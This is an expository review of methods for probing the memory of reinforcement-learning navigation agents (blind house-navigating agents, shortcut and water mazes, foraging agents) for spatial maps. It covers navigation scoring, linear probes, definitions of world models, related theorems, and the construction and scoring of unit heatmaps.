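# Probing the hidden states of reinforcement learning navigation agents for spatial maps and landmark sensitivity

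## What a navigation agent's hidden state is, and what counts as a map

A navigation agent is a program that moves through an environment, usually a simulated one, until it reaches a goal. Many such agents learn the task by reinforcement learning. Their designers reward them for reaching the goal but don't specify how to get there. Many also have a memory, a vector of numbers that a neural network updates at every step. This vector is the agent's hidden state, and the designers don't decide in advance what it will encode. Researchers record it while the agent moves and then test whether it encodes the agent's position, its heading, the landmarks around it, the path it has taken or the layout of its environment. Many of their methods come from neuroscience, as does a long-running disagreement over what would count as a map. Since the 1970s, neuroscientists have used recordings from single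 cells in rats as evidence that the brain holds a map of its surroundings.

### Acting on partial information

The hidden state matters because an agent rarely receives its whole situation at once. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, which includes the agent's position and heading and the arrangement of the walls, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$. If several states produce the same observation, the environment is partially observable. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (2025) gives the simple example of a floor with fewer colours than positions. An agent on a red patch cannot tell from the colour alone which red patch it is on, though the colours it crossed to get there may identify the patch. The agent then uses its hidden state in place of the true state, which it cannot access.

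A recurrent layer, meaning a layer whose output depends on its own previous state as well as on the current input, builds this stand-in step by step:

$$h_t = f(o_t, h_{t-1})$$

The agent draws its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)$, which assigns a probability to each available action given the observation $o_t$ and the memory $h_t$. Most agents in this literature use either a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries one vector from step to step, or a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries two, $h$ and $c$. Each component of these vectors is called a unit.

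During training the agent acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the network's weights so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. A second output of the network provides the expectation by estimating the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted less. This procedure doesn't require the network to record position or layout, so any spatial information in $h_t$ is there because it helped the agent earn reward or because it was present in the inputs.

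### A maze with a shortcut and a house without sight

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a square maze, 300 units on a side, with an invisible target in the top right corner at the end of a corridor. The agent starts below the corridor and can always reach the target by a long route. In some episodes it can also take a shortcut. A pink wall fills the gap when the shortcut is closed, and all the other walls are white. The maze's only landmark therefore disappears whenever the shortcut opens, which complicates any claim about what a unit responds to. The shortcut opens with a probability $p$ that is fixed for each agent. Liu and Borisyuk varied $p$ between agents to imitate the different home environments of people in Salt Lake City, which has a street grid, and Padua, which has irregular lanes.

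The agent senses the maze through 12 sight lines. Each returns the distance to the wall it hits and a two-number code for the wall's colour, so an observation has 36 numbers. The agent can turn left or right by 0.2 radians, move forward 10 units or stay still. It earns a reward of 1 at the target and nothing otherwise. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. Every layer of the network has 64 units. The GRU is the last layer before the network splits into a branch that selects actions and a branch that estimates return. Liu and Borisyuk recorded from the GRU because both branches use its output.

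Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied an agent with no camera or touch sensor. It moves through three-dimensional scans of real houses, 0.25 metres or 10 degrees at a time, towards a goal given as coordinates relative to its starting point. To succeed, it must issue a stop action within 0.2 metres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Its only sensor registers its own motion. The system adds up these movements, so each observation contains the agent's current position and heading relative to the start, along with the goal. The agent can detect a wall only when a forward step moves it less than the full 0.25 metres.

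The blind agent's memory is far larger than the maze agent's. Its LSTM has three layers of 512 units, and each layer carries both $h$ and $c$, which makes 3 × 512 × 2 = 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned scenes and tested it in 18 new ones. The agent earned reward for reducing the length of the shortest path to the goal, with a bonus of 2.5 for stopping in the right place and a small penalty for every step.

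The maze agent's input shows walls but not position, while the blind agent's input gives position but not walls. Recovering the current position from the maze agent's hidden state is therefore somewhat interesting, but a position recovered from the blind agent's would be little more than a copy of its input.

They also differ in where knowledge of the layout can be stored. Apart from the shortcut, the maze is the same in every episode, so training can build its layout into the weights, and the hidden state only has to track the agent's position and whether the gap is open. The blind agent enters a new house with an empty memory, so anything its hidden state contains about that house must have been acquired during the episode. To test how much this matters, Wijmans and colleagues trained the same design in a single house with fixed coordinates. That agent memorised the shortest paths, never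 learned to follow walls, and failed every episode in a new house.

In more recent environments, the agent gets neither kind of information. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) place an agent with a 512-unit GRU in an arena of 96 by 96 cells, where it sees a 9 by 11 window. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and the arena is new in every episode.

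### Scoring the route

A success rate conceals how far an agent wandered before it arrived. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a measure that combines the two, success weighted by path length (SPL). Each test episode receives a score:

$$\text{score} = S \times \frac{d}{\max(d, L)}$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if not, $d$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $L$ is the length of the path that the agent took. SPL is the mean of these scores over all test episodes. An agent that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. So does an agent that fails half the time and takes the perfect route the other half. (Wijmans and colleagues print a minimum in place of the maximum in their appendix, evidently a slip, since on that formula no successful episode could score below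 1.)

The blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes with an SPL of 62.9%. Wijmans and colleagues also ran a "Bug" algorithm, a fixed rule that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits, with an oracle that always supplied the better direction to turn. It succeeded every time, but its SPL was only 46%. In earlier work, an agent with a depth camera had reached 94.0% success and an SPL of 83.0%. The blind agent's routes were therefore less efficient than the depth-camera agent's but clearly more efficient than the Bug algorithm's, even with the oracle, which is a good reason to examine the blind agent's memory.

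*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out three weaknesses of SPL: it ignores turning on the spot, its all-or-nothing success term makes averages noisy, and a small detour lowers the score more on a short path than on a long one. So scores from datasets with different path lengths are not comparable, and SPL is safest for comparing agents on the same episodes. Liu and Borisyuk instead count the steps to the target and how often an agent takes the shortcut when it is open.

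### From place cells to probes

The search for spatial units in a network follows earlier work on spatial cells in the rat. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Each place cell fires when the animal is in a particular part of its enclosure, whichever way it faces. Head-direction cells fire when the head points in a certain direction, wherever the animal is. Grid cells, discovered in 2005 in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Visible landmarks anchor all three types. If an experimenter rotates the landmarks, the cells' preferred places and directions tend to rotate too.

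The same procedure works on a network. A researcher averages one unit's activity at each place in the environment and draws the result as a spatial heatmap, then looks for units that favour a spot. But a network can also spread information across many units, none of which looks spatial on its own. A probe, or decoder, takes the whole hidden state at once. In its linear form it is

$$y = Wh + b$$

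where $h$ is a recorded hidden state, $y$ is the fact to predict, and the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ come from fitting the equation to recordings. To predict two position coordinates from the blind agent's memory, $W$ needs 2 × 3,072 entries. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the last step ended in a collision, the same weighted sum passes through a logistic function and yields a probability. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, to predict how far the agent's past or future position lies from its present one.

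The researcher must keep the agent's weights frozen while fitting the probe, so that the fitting cannot add information to the agent's memory, and must score the probe on recordings not used in the fit. The probe should also be simple, because a powerful decoder might compute the answer itself from raw sensor readings that passed through the memory. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, warn that success with a very complex decoder reveals little about the network.

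Wijmans and colleagues also use the word "probe" for a second navigation agent that starts with the first agent's final memory. This probe agent is separate from the probe with parameters $W$ and $b$.

### What counts as a representation, and as a map

If a probe works, Liu and Borisyuk would say that the network has a representation, which they describe as a correlation between the state of the environment and the activity of the network. They add that representations act as "an internal model of the world". In their formal definition, a layer with $n$ units represents a feature $x$ with $d$ dimensions if some mapping $\phi: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^d$ turns the layer's activity into $x$. They consider finding such a mapping impractical and instead measure correlates of position, landmark and route.

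This is a generous definition. If any mapping will do, a network represents nearly everything that its activity has not lost, and the step from correlation to model is a long one. Li and colleagues set a higher bar for what they call a world model. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images of a living room; the model, if there is one, is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan. A simple function has to be able to extract it from the network's activity, and three further conditions rule out trivial cases:

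- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can extract it from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function can extract it from the output, so that the task did not force it on the network.
- It is *causal* if the network's behaviour depends on it, so that changing it changes the behaviour in a predictable way.

The blind agent's current position fails the first condition, because the sensor supplies it. The position signal in some of the foraging agents fails the second, because in part of their experiments Simmons-Edler and colleagues added a training objective that required the network to output its own position. Even this stricter standard concerns only the present state of the world, since Li and colleagues do not require a network to work out what its actions would lead to.

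The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in the 1940s that rats form something like a field map of a maze. O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), summarising their book on the hippocampus, described such a cognitive map as a set of representations of places, connected by rules that stand for the distances and directions between them. An animal with a cognitive map can locate itself and other things, head for a place it cannot perceive, and get from one place to another by any available route. O'Keefe and Nadel contrasted this with two simpler strategies that can bring a rat to its food without a map. In guidance the animal approaches a cue ("go to the light"), and in orientation it makes a set movement at a cue, such as a right-angle turn at a corner.

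Psychologists who test people in mazes like the shortcut maze take the use of shortcuts as a sign of map-like knowledge. But an agent that has repeatedly encountered the open gap in training could do just as well with a simple guidance rule, which is to go through it if there is no pink wall.

Wijmans and colleagues take a middle position. They define a map as a spatial representation of the environment that enables intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and they report evidence for one in the blind agent's memory. They concede that it does not fully meet O'Keefe and Nadel's definition. A cognitive map in that strict sense lets an animal reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it is, whereas the blind agent receives its position at every step. The strict sense also implies a mechanism, the place and grid cells, and Wijmans and colleagues make no claim about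 how the LSTM stores spatial information. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the word more sparingly, writing of the absence of an explicit spatial map even though their foraging agents return to remembered food patches by direct routes. Even rats do not entirely fit the strict account. Work on larger and more complicated spaces suggests a patchwork of fragments, not all of which preserve distance.

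A unit's activity can follow position closely without meeting any of these definitions of a map. Suppose one unit in the shortcut maze only summed the 12 current distance readings and reversed the sign. In a corner or the narrow corridor, walls are close in most directions, so the unit's average activity over all headings would be higher there than in the open middle, and its heatmap would look spatial. But the unit needs no memory and encodes nothing about the distance or direction from one place to another. It also fails the first condition of Li and colleagues, because its activity is a linear function of the input.

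Real place cells are open to a similar doubt. *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric* raises the possibility that a place cell signals only that the animal recognises a spot, such as one by the door, without encoding where the door is relative to anywhere else. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, also found place-like units in networks for recognising objects rather than navigating, even in networks with random weights.

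## Choosing what to look for, the task and the recordings

Place-like units appear even in networks with random weights, so much of what a recording can show depends on how researchers first choose the variable to look for, the task, the training objective, and the layer, episodes and stages of training to record. A bad choice of any of these can produce a clear heatmap or an accurate probe that has little to do with the agent's memory.

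### Variables the agent has to remember

A variable is worth looking for if the agent needs it and can't get it from the current observation. The blind agent receives its position, its heading, the goal's coordinates, its previous action and its distance to the goal (capped at half a metre) at every step, so none of these is worth looking for.

Past positions and free space are not among the agent's inputs, so probing for them tests its memory. Collisions are a weaker test, because the agent needs to remember only its position from the previous step to notice that a forward step fell short.

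A decoder can sometimes predict even a well-chosen variable from the agent's current input. Ten steps cover at most 2.5 metres, so an agent 20 metres from its start was also roughly 20 metres away ten steps ago. A decoder asked to output the old coordinates would do well by returning the present ones. Wijmans and colleagues instead had their decoder predict the displacement between the two positions. The present position still carries some information about this displacement, because the agent must have come from the start, so the fairest comparison is with a decoder that receives only the current observation.

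For an agent that can see, the answer depends on the cues around it. In the Morris water maze, a standard test for rodents, the animal swims in a pool of opaque water until it finds a hidden platform. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated it as a square box, 300 units on a side, with an invisible platform near the south-east corner. They trained agents in seven versions that differ only in the cues on the walls:

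| Cue on the walls | Availability | What trained agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Four colours, or two arranged asymmetrically | Always in view | Went straight to the platform |
| Poster on the east wall | In view for most of the route | Went straight to the platform, after a stage of trying corners |
| Poster on the north or west wall | Often out of view on the way | Mixed direct routes, trying corners and circling |
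| Two colours arranged symmetrically | In view, but two corners look alike | Tried one corner, then the other |
| One colour | None; all corners look alike | Went round the corners in turn |

A successful position probe shows little about memory when there are four wall colours, since the current view may be enough to determine position. With the poster on the north wall, the agent does best if it finds the poster once, works out its own position, and then heads for the platform without turning back to look, so position is worth decoding. With two symmetric colours, the agent cannot know which half of the box it is in until it has tried a corner. A probe that identifies the correct half before then suggests a leak in the analysis.

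Researchers can also check directly whether the agent uses its memory. Before each action, Wijmans and colleagues cleared the blind agent's LSTM and fed it only the latest $k$ observations. With $k = 1$, success fell almost to zero. Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89.1 metres on average. Because the agent had not been trained under this restriction, Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed memory span. These did better at the same $k$, but even a span of 256 steps, the longest they could feasibly train, did not match unlimited memory. The blind agent therefore remembers something over long stretches, though this test does not show what it remembers.

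### What theory predicts about memory

Theorists have asked whether competence alone guarantees that an agent knows its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that accepts goals with several stages, such as reaching one place and then another. For every goal of up to $n$ stages, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of these probabilities, with an error of at most

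$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate a probability. Suppose a door opens with probability $p$ when the agent pushes it. The agent meets its goal if it turns left first and then sees the door open at most 40 times in 100 pushes, or if it turns right first and then sees it open more than 40 times. A competent agent first makes the turn paired with the more likely outcome. Repeating this with other thresholds shows where the agent switches turns, and that threshold divided by 100 is an estimate of $p$. For a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$), with $n = 101$ and $p = 0.5$, the error is at most about 0.07.

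Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a predictor of what actions lead to, whereas Li and colleagues require only an encoding of the present state. Richens and colleagues extract the model from the agent's behaviour, without examining its activations. They state that their theorem does not establish that the agent plans with the model, and that it covers only environments the agent observes fully, which excludes the blind agent. The theorem would also give no useful bound for the blind agent because its goals have a single stage, reaching a point ($n = 1$).

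Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to partially observable environments and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. These conditions seem much closer to those of the agents in this literature. But Cifuentes points out that, in the proof, an agent can satisfy its goals by choosing the first action well and then wandering at random for as long as it takes, so it only needs to know which of two outcomes is likelier. The goals also refer to the true states; if they referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking time might also make the theorem false, and navigation agents generally face time pressure, from a small penalty per step or a limit on episode length.

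*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) deals with memory itself. The agent acts in one of several versions of an environment, called domains, and has to work out which one from its own experience. It chooses each action using only its memory and its goal. Suppose the agent has to pass the same junction in two domains, and the right action there in one is wrong in the other. If it arrived with the same memory in both, it would act the same way and fail in one. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both domains must therefore arrive at the junction with different memories.

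Yamin and colleagues also prove how different. They measure the gap between the two distributions of memories by their total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It is at least

$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i} g}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent falls short of the best achievable return, $\rho$ is a lower bound on its probability of reaching the junction, $\gamma^{t_i}$ is the discount on rewards by the time it gets there in domain $i$, and $g$ is the cost of a wrong action. If the agent always reaches the junction, the discount is 0.9, a wrong action costs 0.5 and the agent falls 0.01 short, the distance is at least 0.95.

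Separate memories need not contain anything like a model of the environment. For that, Yamin and colleagues make a stronger assumption. They add auxiliary goals that depend only on the next state, for example "be in the cell to the north after one step". The value of an action for this goal is simply the probability that it leads there. They call a memory value-sufficient if some function can compute the values of all such goals from it to within $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$. In that case there is a decoder $D$ that takes the memory $m$ and an action $a$ and approximates the probabilities of the next state:

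$$d\big(D(m,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le 2(\varepsilon_{\text{val}} + \varepsilon_{\text{span}})$$

Here $d$ is the largest difference between two distributions on a chosen set of test functions, and $\varepsilon_{\text{span}}$ is the error with which the auxiliary goals reproduce those functions. For the proof, suppose two histories leave the agent with the same memory. The value function then gives the same estimate for both. Each estimate is within $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$ of the true value, so the true values differ by at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$. Replacing the auxiliary goals with the test functions adds at most $\varepsilon_{\text{span}}$ for each history. All histories that end in the same memory therefore have nearly the same next-state probabilities, and the decoder can return those of any one of them.

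The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the value of every one-step goal can be computed from the agent's memory. A memory like this effectively contains one-step predictions already, and good performance on ordinary goals does not guarantee that an agent has such a memory.

Yamin and colleagues tested both theorems in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor ends at a fork with one arm leading up and the other down. In one of its two domains the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and the agent can find out which domain it is in only by trying an arm. On an agent's first arrival at the fork, a linear probe of its memory identified the domain 48% of the time, no better than guessing. On later visits the probe was right 97% of the time for an agent with a GRU and 50% of the time for an agent without memory.

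They then trained a small neural network to predict the next state from the GRU's hidden state and the chosen action. At the fork its error was 0.17, against a baseline of 0.46 for always guessing the most frequent next state. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because on a first visit the agent's experience contains no information about the domain. For the agent without memory, the error was 0.28, the same as its baseline. A second GRU agent, which also received its previous action, had an error of 0.28 too, but its baseline was 0.48. The baselines differ because the agents behave differently at the fork, so only the improvement over each agent's own baseline is meaningful.

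Agents that performed better were not always easier to decode. An agent with no recurrent layer, which received its last three steps as input instead, reached the correct end in 88% of episodes, compared with 75% for the first GRU agent. Yet decoding from its last hidden layer lowered the error only from 0.47 to 0.33. All these agents learned only the two ordinary goals, going to the upper or lower end, so the experiment agrees with the decoder theorem's conclusion but does not test its assumption.

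These theorems don't establish which units carry the information or in what format. They guarantee only that a decoder exists, and it could be far more complicated than a linear probe. The decoder also recovers only what each action would do at the agent's current location, which is much less than a floor plan. The theorem about junctions is more useful for choosing a variable, because it suggests probing for facts that change the right action at a place where the agent can't observe them. In the shortcut maze, whether the gap is open is such a fact wherever the agent can't see the gap and the better route depends on it.

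### Training objectives that already require the answer

An agent may encode a variable simply because its designers trained it to output that variable. The position objective in some of the foraging experiments is an example. Simmons-Edler and colleagues added this term to the usual PPO loss:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the agent's true position relative to where it began, and $\hat{p}_t$ is the position the network outputs. The extra output layer receives the same GRU state as the action and value layers, so training it changes the hidden state directly. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this objective, their decoders recovered position no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones.

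Simmons-Edler and colleagues' main claim is that planning-like behaviour can emerge in agents without an explicit world model. That behaviour may well have emerged, but the position signal did not come from reward alone. They themselves suggest that the agents could not learn to encode position from the PPO objective.

Engineering that nobody intended as part of an experiment can cause the same problem. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a robot at Naver Labs Europe that drives to a goal in a real building, using a camera and range sensors. The robot receives fixed goal coordinates relative to its starting point, so as it moves it has to work out the goal's direction and distance from its current position. To help with this, they added a linear output that predicts the goal's position relative to the robot from the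 GRU state, and trained it with exact positions from the simulator.

A linear probe for the goal's relative position would therefore succeed by design. Success in probing for the robot's own position would also be suspect, because that position can be calculated from the goal's fixed coordinates, the goal's relative position and the robot's heading. The layout of the building and the area already explored are still fair targets, because the extra output does not cover them.

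The water-maze study shows how much such objectives can change the results. Liu and Borisyuk gave some agents an additional task and compared them with control agents that had none. In some of these tasks, the agent had to output a number, such as its distance to the platform. In others, it had to choose a category, such as the quadrant it was in or the wall it was facing, or it earned small extra rewards, for example for visiting new areas. Liu and Borisyuk then scored how strongly each unit's activity depended on place and on direction.

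The category tasks consistently raised the spatial scores above those of the controls, and the quadrant task raised them most. Every type of additional task except the extra rewards raised the direction scores, with the largest gains from tasks that involve heading. One would expect this if the units encoded what the agents had to report. Liu and Borisyuk attached the extra outputs to the end of the branch that selects actions and recorded from the first layer of that branch, so training on the additional tasks adjusted the recorded units.

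Agents trained on the category tasks also navigated better by the end of training, so their units may have become more spatial, and scored higher, either because the task required it or because good navigation does. Comparing them with equally good agents that had no additional task would help separate these explanations. Agents with an auxiliary position objective are still useful for checking the method. If a probe can't find position even in an agent trained to output it, the probe is probably at fault.

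Even the main reward can make some variables poor choices for probing. The blind agent earns reward for shortening the remaining path to the goal, so the return its value output is trained to estimate is closely tied to the length of that path. A probe for path length would therefore recover something close to a training target.

### Tasks that simpler strategies cannot solve

If an agent can solve its task without a map, its success isn't evidence that it has one. Wijmans and colleagues used a blind agent partly because it can't steer by landmarks. It could still follow walls without a map, as the Bug algorithm does, so that algorithm is the natural comparison.

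The agent's advantage over the Bug is that it takes more efficient routes. Its SPL was about 17 points higher, even though an oracle chose the Bug's turns. Simply walking straight also earned little credit, because in all 1,008 test episodes the shortest path was at least 1.1 times as long as the straight line from start to goal.

The gap in SPL shows that the agent does more than follow walls, but it doesn't show that the agent remembers the particular house it is in. The agent could have learned general regularities of houses from its many training scenes, such as how far a wall tends to run before a doorway, and stored them in its weights.

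The agents that memorised a single house show the role of the weights more clearly. Wijmans and colleagues ran that experiment separately in three houses, and the average SPL during training was 99%. The experiment changed both the number of houses and the coordinate system, so it can't separate their effects. With both changes, though, the agent's position and heading fully determine its situation, so it has little need for memory.

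A fixed building also makes it hard to tell whether the hidden state encodes the layout. The hidden state contains the agent's position, if only as a copy of the input, and each position in a fixed building always has the same walls around it. A probe could learn which walls go with which position during fitting and appear to find a floor plan in the hidden state. Testing the probe in buildings that are new to both it and the agent avoids this problem. The water maze and the shortcut maze each have a fixed floor plan, apart from the gap, so they are better suited to questions about position, heading and the state of the gap than about layout.

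Giving the agent more information can make the task less useful for studying spatial maps. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence that a floor plan could be decoded from an agent with a depth camera. They conjecture that map-building emerges only when a task has no "trivial" solution. This is plausible, but they did not identify the simple solution that the sighted agent would be using. The agent may instead keep a sparser record, such as a network of connected places, and use its camera for the details.

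Classifying behaviour doesn't settle which strategy an agent uses either. Liu and Borisyuk trained an image classifier to sort drawings of the water-maze agents' paths into types such as direct navigation, trying corners and circling, and it was right about 80% of the time. In the version with two symmetric colours, a good agent follows the same strategy in every episode, going to one of the two possible corners and then, if it finds nothing, to the other. But the classifier labelled about half of the episodes as direct navigation, because in those episodes the first corner happened to be the right one.

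### Layers, episodes and checkpoints

Liu and Borisyuk recorded from different layers in their two studies. In the water-maze network, a 16-unit GRU receives the observation and passes its output to a two-layer action branch and a two-layer value branch. They recorded from the first layer of the action branch because they found "the most visually compelling representations" there. For the shortcut maze, they chose the GRU for its role in the network, which is to store information and feed both branches.

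The second choice suits a question about memory better. A layer in the action branch has no memory of its own, because it computes its activity afresh at each step from the GRU's output. A spatial unit there is evidence that information about place reaches the policy, but the hidden state may hold that information in a different form, or the GRU may only be passing on information from the current view.

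Looking at five layers and keeping the one with the clearest maps also tends to overstate how spatial the network is, because the best-looking layer may look best partly by chance. The procedure also favours single units with smooth patches of activity over information spread across many units. A researcher can avoid the overstatement by choosing the layer on one group of agents and reporting scores from another, or by reporting every layer. Wijmans and colleagues avoided the choice by giving their probes all three LSTM layers.

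The next decision is where the recorded episodes should start. In the water maze, Liu and Borisyuk used 100 random starting positions and added 116 along the outer edge, each facing the centre. The agent followed its own policy from each of these 216 positions until the episode ended. The extra starts ensure some data from the edges, but after the first few steps the agent's policy determines which positions are recorded. An agent that circles the box provides almost no data from the middle, and Liu and Borisyuk note that the circling is visible in the shape of some heatmaps.

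Their way of averaging makes this worse. As printed, the formula adds up a unit's activity near each point and divides by the total number of recorded steps, rather than the number near that point. A unit with constant positive activity would therefore look most active where the agent spent the most time. The later study divides by the weight of the nearby steps, which removes this error, but averages for rarely visited places are still unreliable.

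For the shortcut maze, Liu and Borisyuk generated 50 starting positions and directions and used each twice, once with the gap open and once with it closed. This design is better for studying the effect of the gap because the two sets of episodes begin identically. They can still diverge as soon as the agent reacts to what it sees, and from then on a difference in activity may reflect a different path. Replaying a prescribed trajectory to every agent removes differences in path, but puts agents in situations they might never have reached by themselves.

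Recordings from different stages of training raise a similar difficulty, because an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared early and late agents, they could use only steps 1,000 to 6,000 in each arena because the early agents did not survive as long. For the water maze, Liu and Borisyuk saved eight checkpoints (frozen copies of the network). Four came from the first 300,000 steps, when behaviour changes fastest, and four from later, up to about 2.5 million steps.

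In the shortcut study, Liu and Borisyuk saved 36 checkpoints and changed how they counted time, starting when each agent's average episode length first fell below 180 steps, out of a maximum of 200. They then trained the agent for another 6 million steps. An agent in this maze learns almost nothing until it first reaches the target by chance, which happens sooner if the shortcut is often open. Without the adjustment, agents that often met an open shortcut could have seemed to develop spatial units faster merely because they had found the target earlier. However, two agents at the same adjusted checkpoint may have had different amounts of training, and any spatial structure that formed before the count started is treated as present from the beginning.

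## Mapping the activity of single units over position and heading

Mapping a single unit requires only the agent's position or heading and the unit's activity at each step. But how researchers average and score these data affects which units look spatial, sometimes more than the units themselves do.

### Building a heatmap

For the shortcut maze, Liu and Borisyuk divided the 300 by 300 arena into 30 by 30 squares, each as wide as one forward step. They ran every agent through its 100 test episodes and recorded its position $x_t$ and the activity $h_t$ of each GRU unit at every step $t$. To fill in the square with centre $g$, they averaged the unit's activity over all recorded steps and gave nearby steps more weight:

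$$H(g) = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, h_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_t,g)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is distance and $\sigma$ sets how far the smoothing reaches. A step at distance $\sigma$ from the centre counts 61% as much as a step at the centre, and one at $2\sigma$ counts 14% as much. They then shifted and scaled each heatmap to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so its colours show where the unit was more or less active than its average.

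For the water maze, Liu and Borisyuk also used 30 by 30 points, but with a different weight and a different divisor:

$$A(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t z_t \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_t,g)}{20}\right)$$

Here $z_t$ is the unit's activity and $N$ is the total number of recorded steps across all locations. They centered each value by subtracting the average over all 900 points.

The two formulas give different maps for a unit whose activity is always 1. Suppose the agent spends 90 of 100 steps at one spot and 10 at another spot far away. The first formula correctly gives 1 at both spots, so the map is flat. The second gives about 0.9 at the first spot and 0.1 at the other, and subtracting the average doesn't remove the difference. The second formula's map would not be flat even if the agent covered the floor evenly, because a point in a corner has a quarter as much floor around it as a point in the middle,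 so the unit would look about a quarter as active in the corner.

The second formula adds the agent's occupancy, multiplied by the unit's average activity, to the unit's real variation around that average. It therefore barely distorts the maps of units that average close to zero, and distorts the others in proportion to their average activity.

The first formula has a weakness in places the agent never visited. All the weights there are tiny, but their weighted average is still defined, so each square takes on the value of the nearest visited steps and unvisited floor appears as a smooth patch of colour. It would be safer to leave a square blank if the sum of its weights is very small.

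The shortcut-maze heatmaps also pool episodes with the gap open and episodes with it closed. If a unit is active near the gap only when the pink wall is there, its heatmap would average two different maps. Liu and Borisyuk measure landmark sensitivity by comparing those two maps.

The resulting heatmaps vary a lot. In the shortcut maze, some units are most active in a corner, in the corridor or around the corridor's entrance, and some have heatmaps with a centre that contrasts with its surroundings. Other heatmaps look like noise. It is easy to pick out attractive examples from 64 units, so the studies also score every unit.

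### Scoring a map of position

In the shortcut maze, Liu and Borisyuk scored how smooth each heatmap is. They slid a window of 5 by 5 squares over the map, calculated the standard deviation of the 25 values inside it, and averaged over all 676 positions of the window:

$$\text{mean local variance} = \frac{1}{676}\sum_{W} \sqrt{\frac{1}{25}\sum_{g\in W}\left(H(g)-\bar H_W\right)^2}$$

$\bar H_W$ is the average inside window $W$. The name is misleading, as they acknowledge, because the score averages standard deviations, not variances. A low score means that neighbouring squares have similar values, which they interpret as a stronger encoding of location.

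Every heatmap is scaled to the same variance, so the score doesn't depend on how much a unit's activity changes. A unit that drifts smoothly between 0.500 and 0.501 across the arena scores as well as one that goes just as smoothly from 0 to 1. The score also doesn't measure how reliable a unit's activity is from one visit to the next, because the heatmap averages the visits. Correlating heatmaps from two halves of the episodes would measure this reliability directly.

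The water-maze score works with pairs of points. For all pairs in which both values $\tilde a$ (activity after subtracting the average) are positive, Liu and Borisyuk computed

$$S_+ = \sum_{i,j} \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)}{50}\right)\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j$$

and they did the same for the negative values to get $S_-$. The score is

$$S = \frac{S_+ + S_-}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}$$

High values mean that points of the same sign lie close together. A pair 10 units apart counts for 0.82 and a pair 100 units apart for 0.14. A unit with several separate patches of activity therefore scores lower than one with a single large patch, even if both respond equally reliably to position. Liu and Borisyuk say that their scores are not designed to detect periodic patterns. The printed heatmap formula also affects this score, because a unit with constant activity would receive the same score as a map of the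 agent's occupancy, which could be high if the agent keeps to one part of the box.

### Spatial information

Neuroscientists more often use a score from information theory. Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues (1992), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, asked how much an observer who cannot see a rat learns about its position from a single spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires:

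$$I = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}\,\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of time the rat spends in square $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the cell's average firing rate there, and $\bar\lambda$ is its average rate overall. If a cell fires only in one quarter of an evenly visited arena, its rate in that quarter is four times its overall average. The other three quarters contribute nothing, so the score is $\tfrac14 \times 4 \times \log_2 4 = 2$ bits per spike. A cell that fires at the same rate everywhere scores 0.

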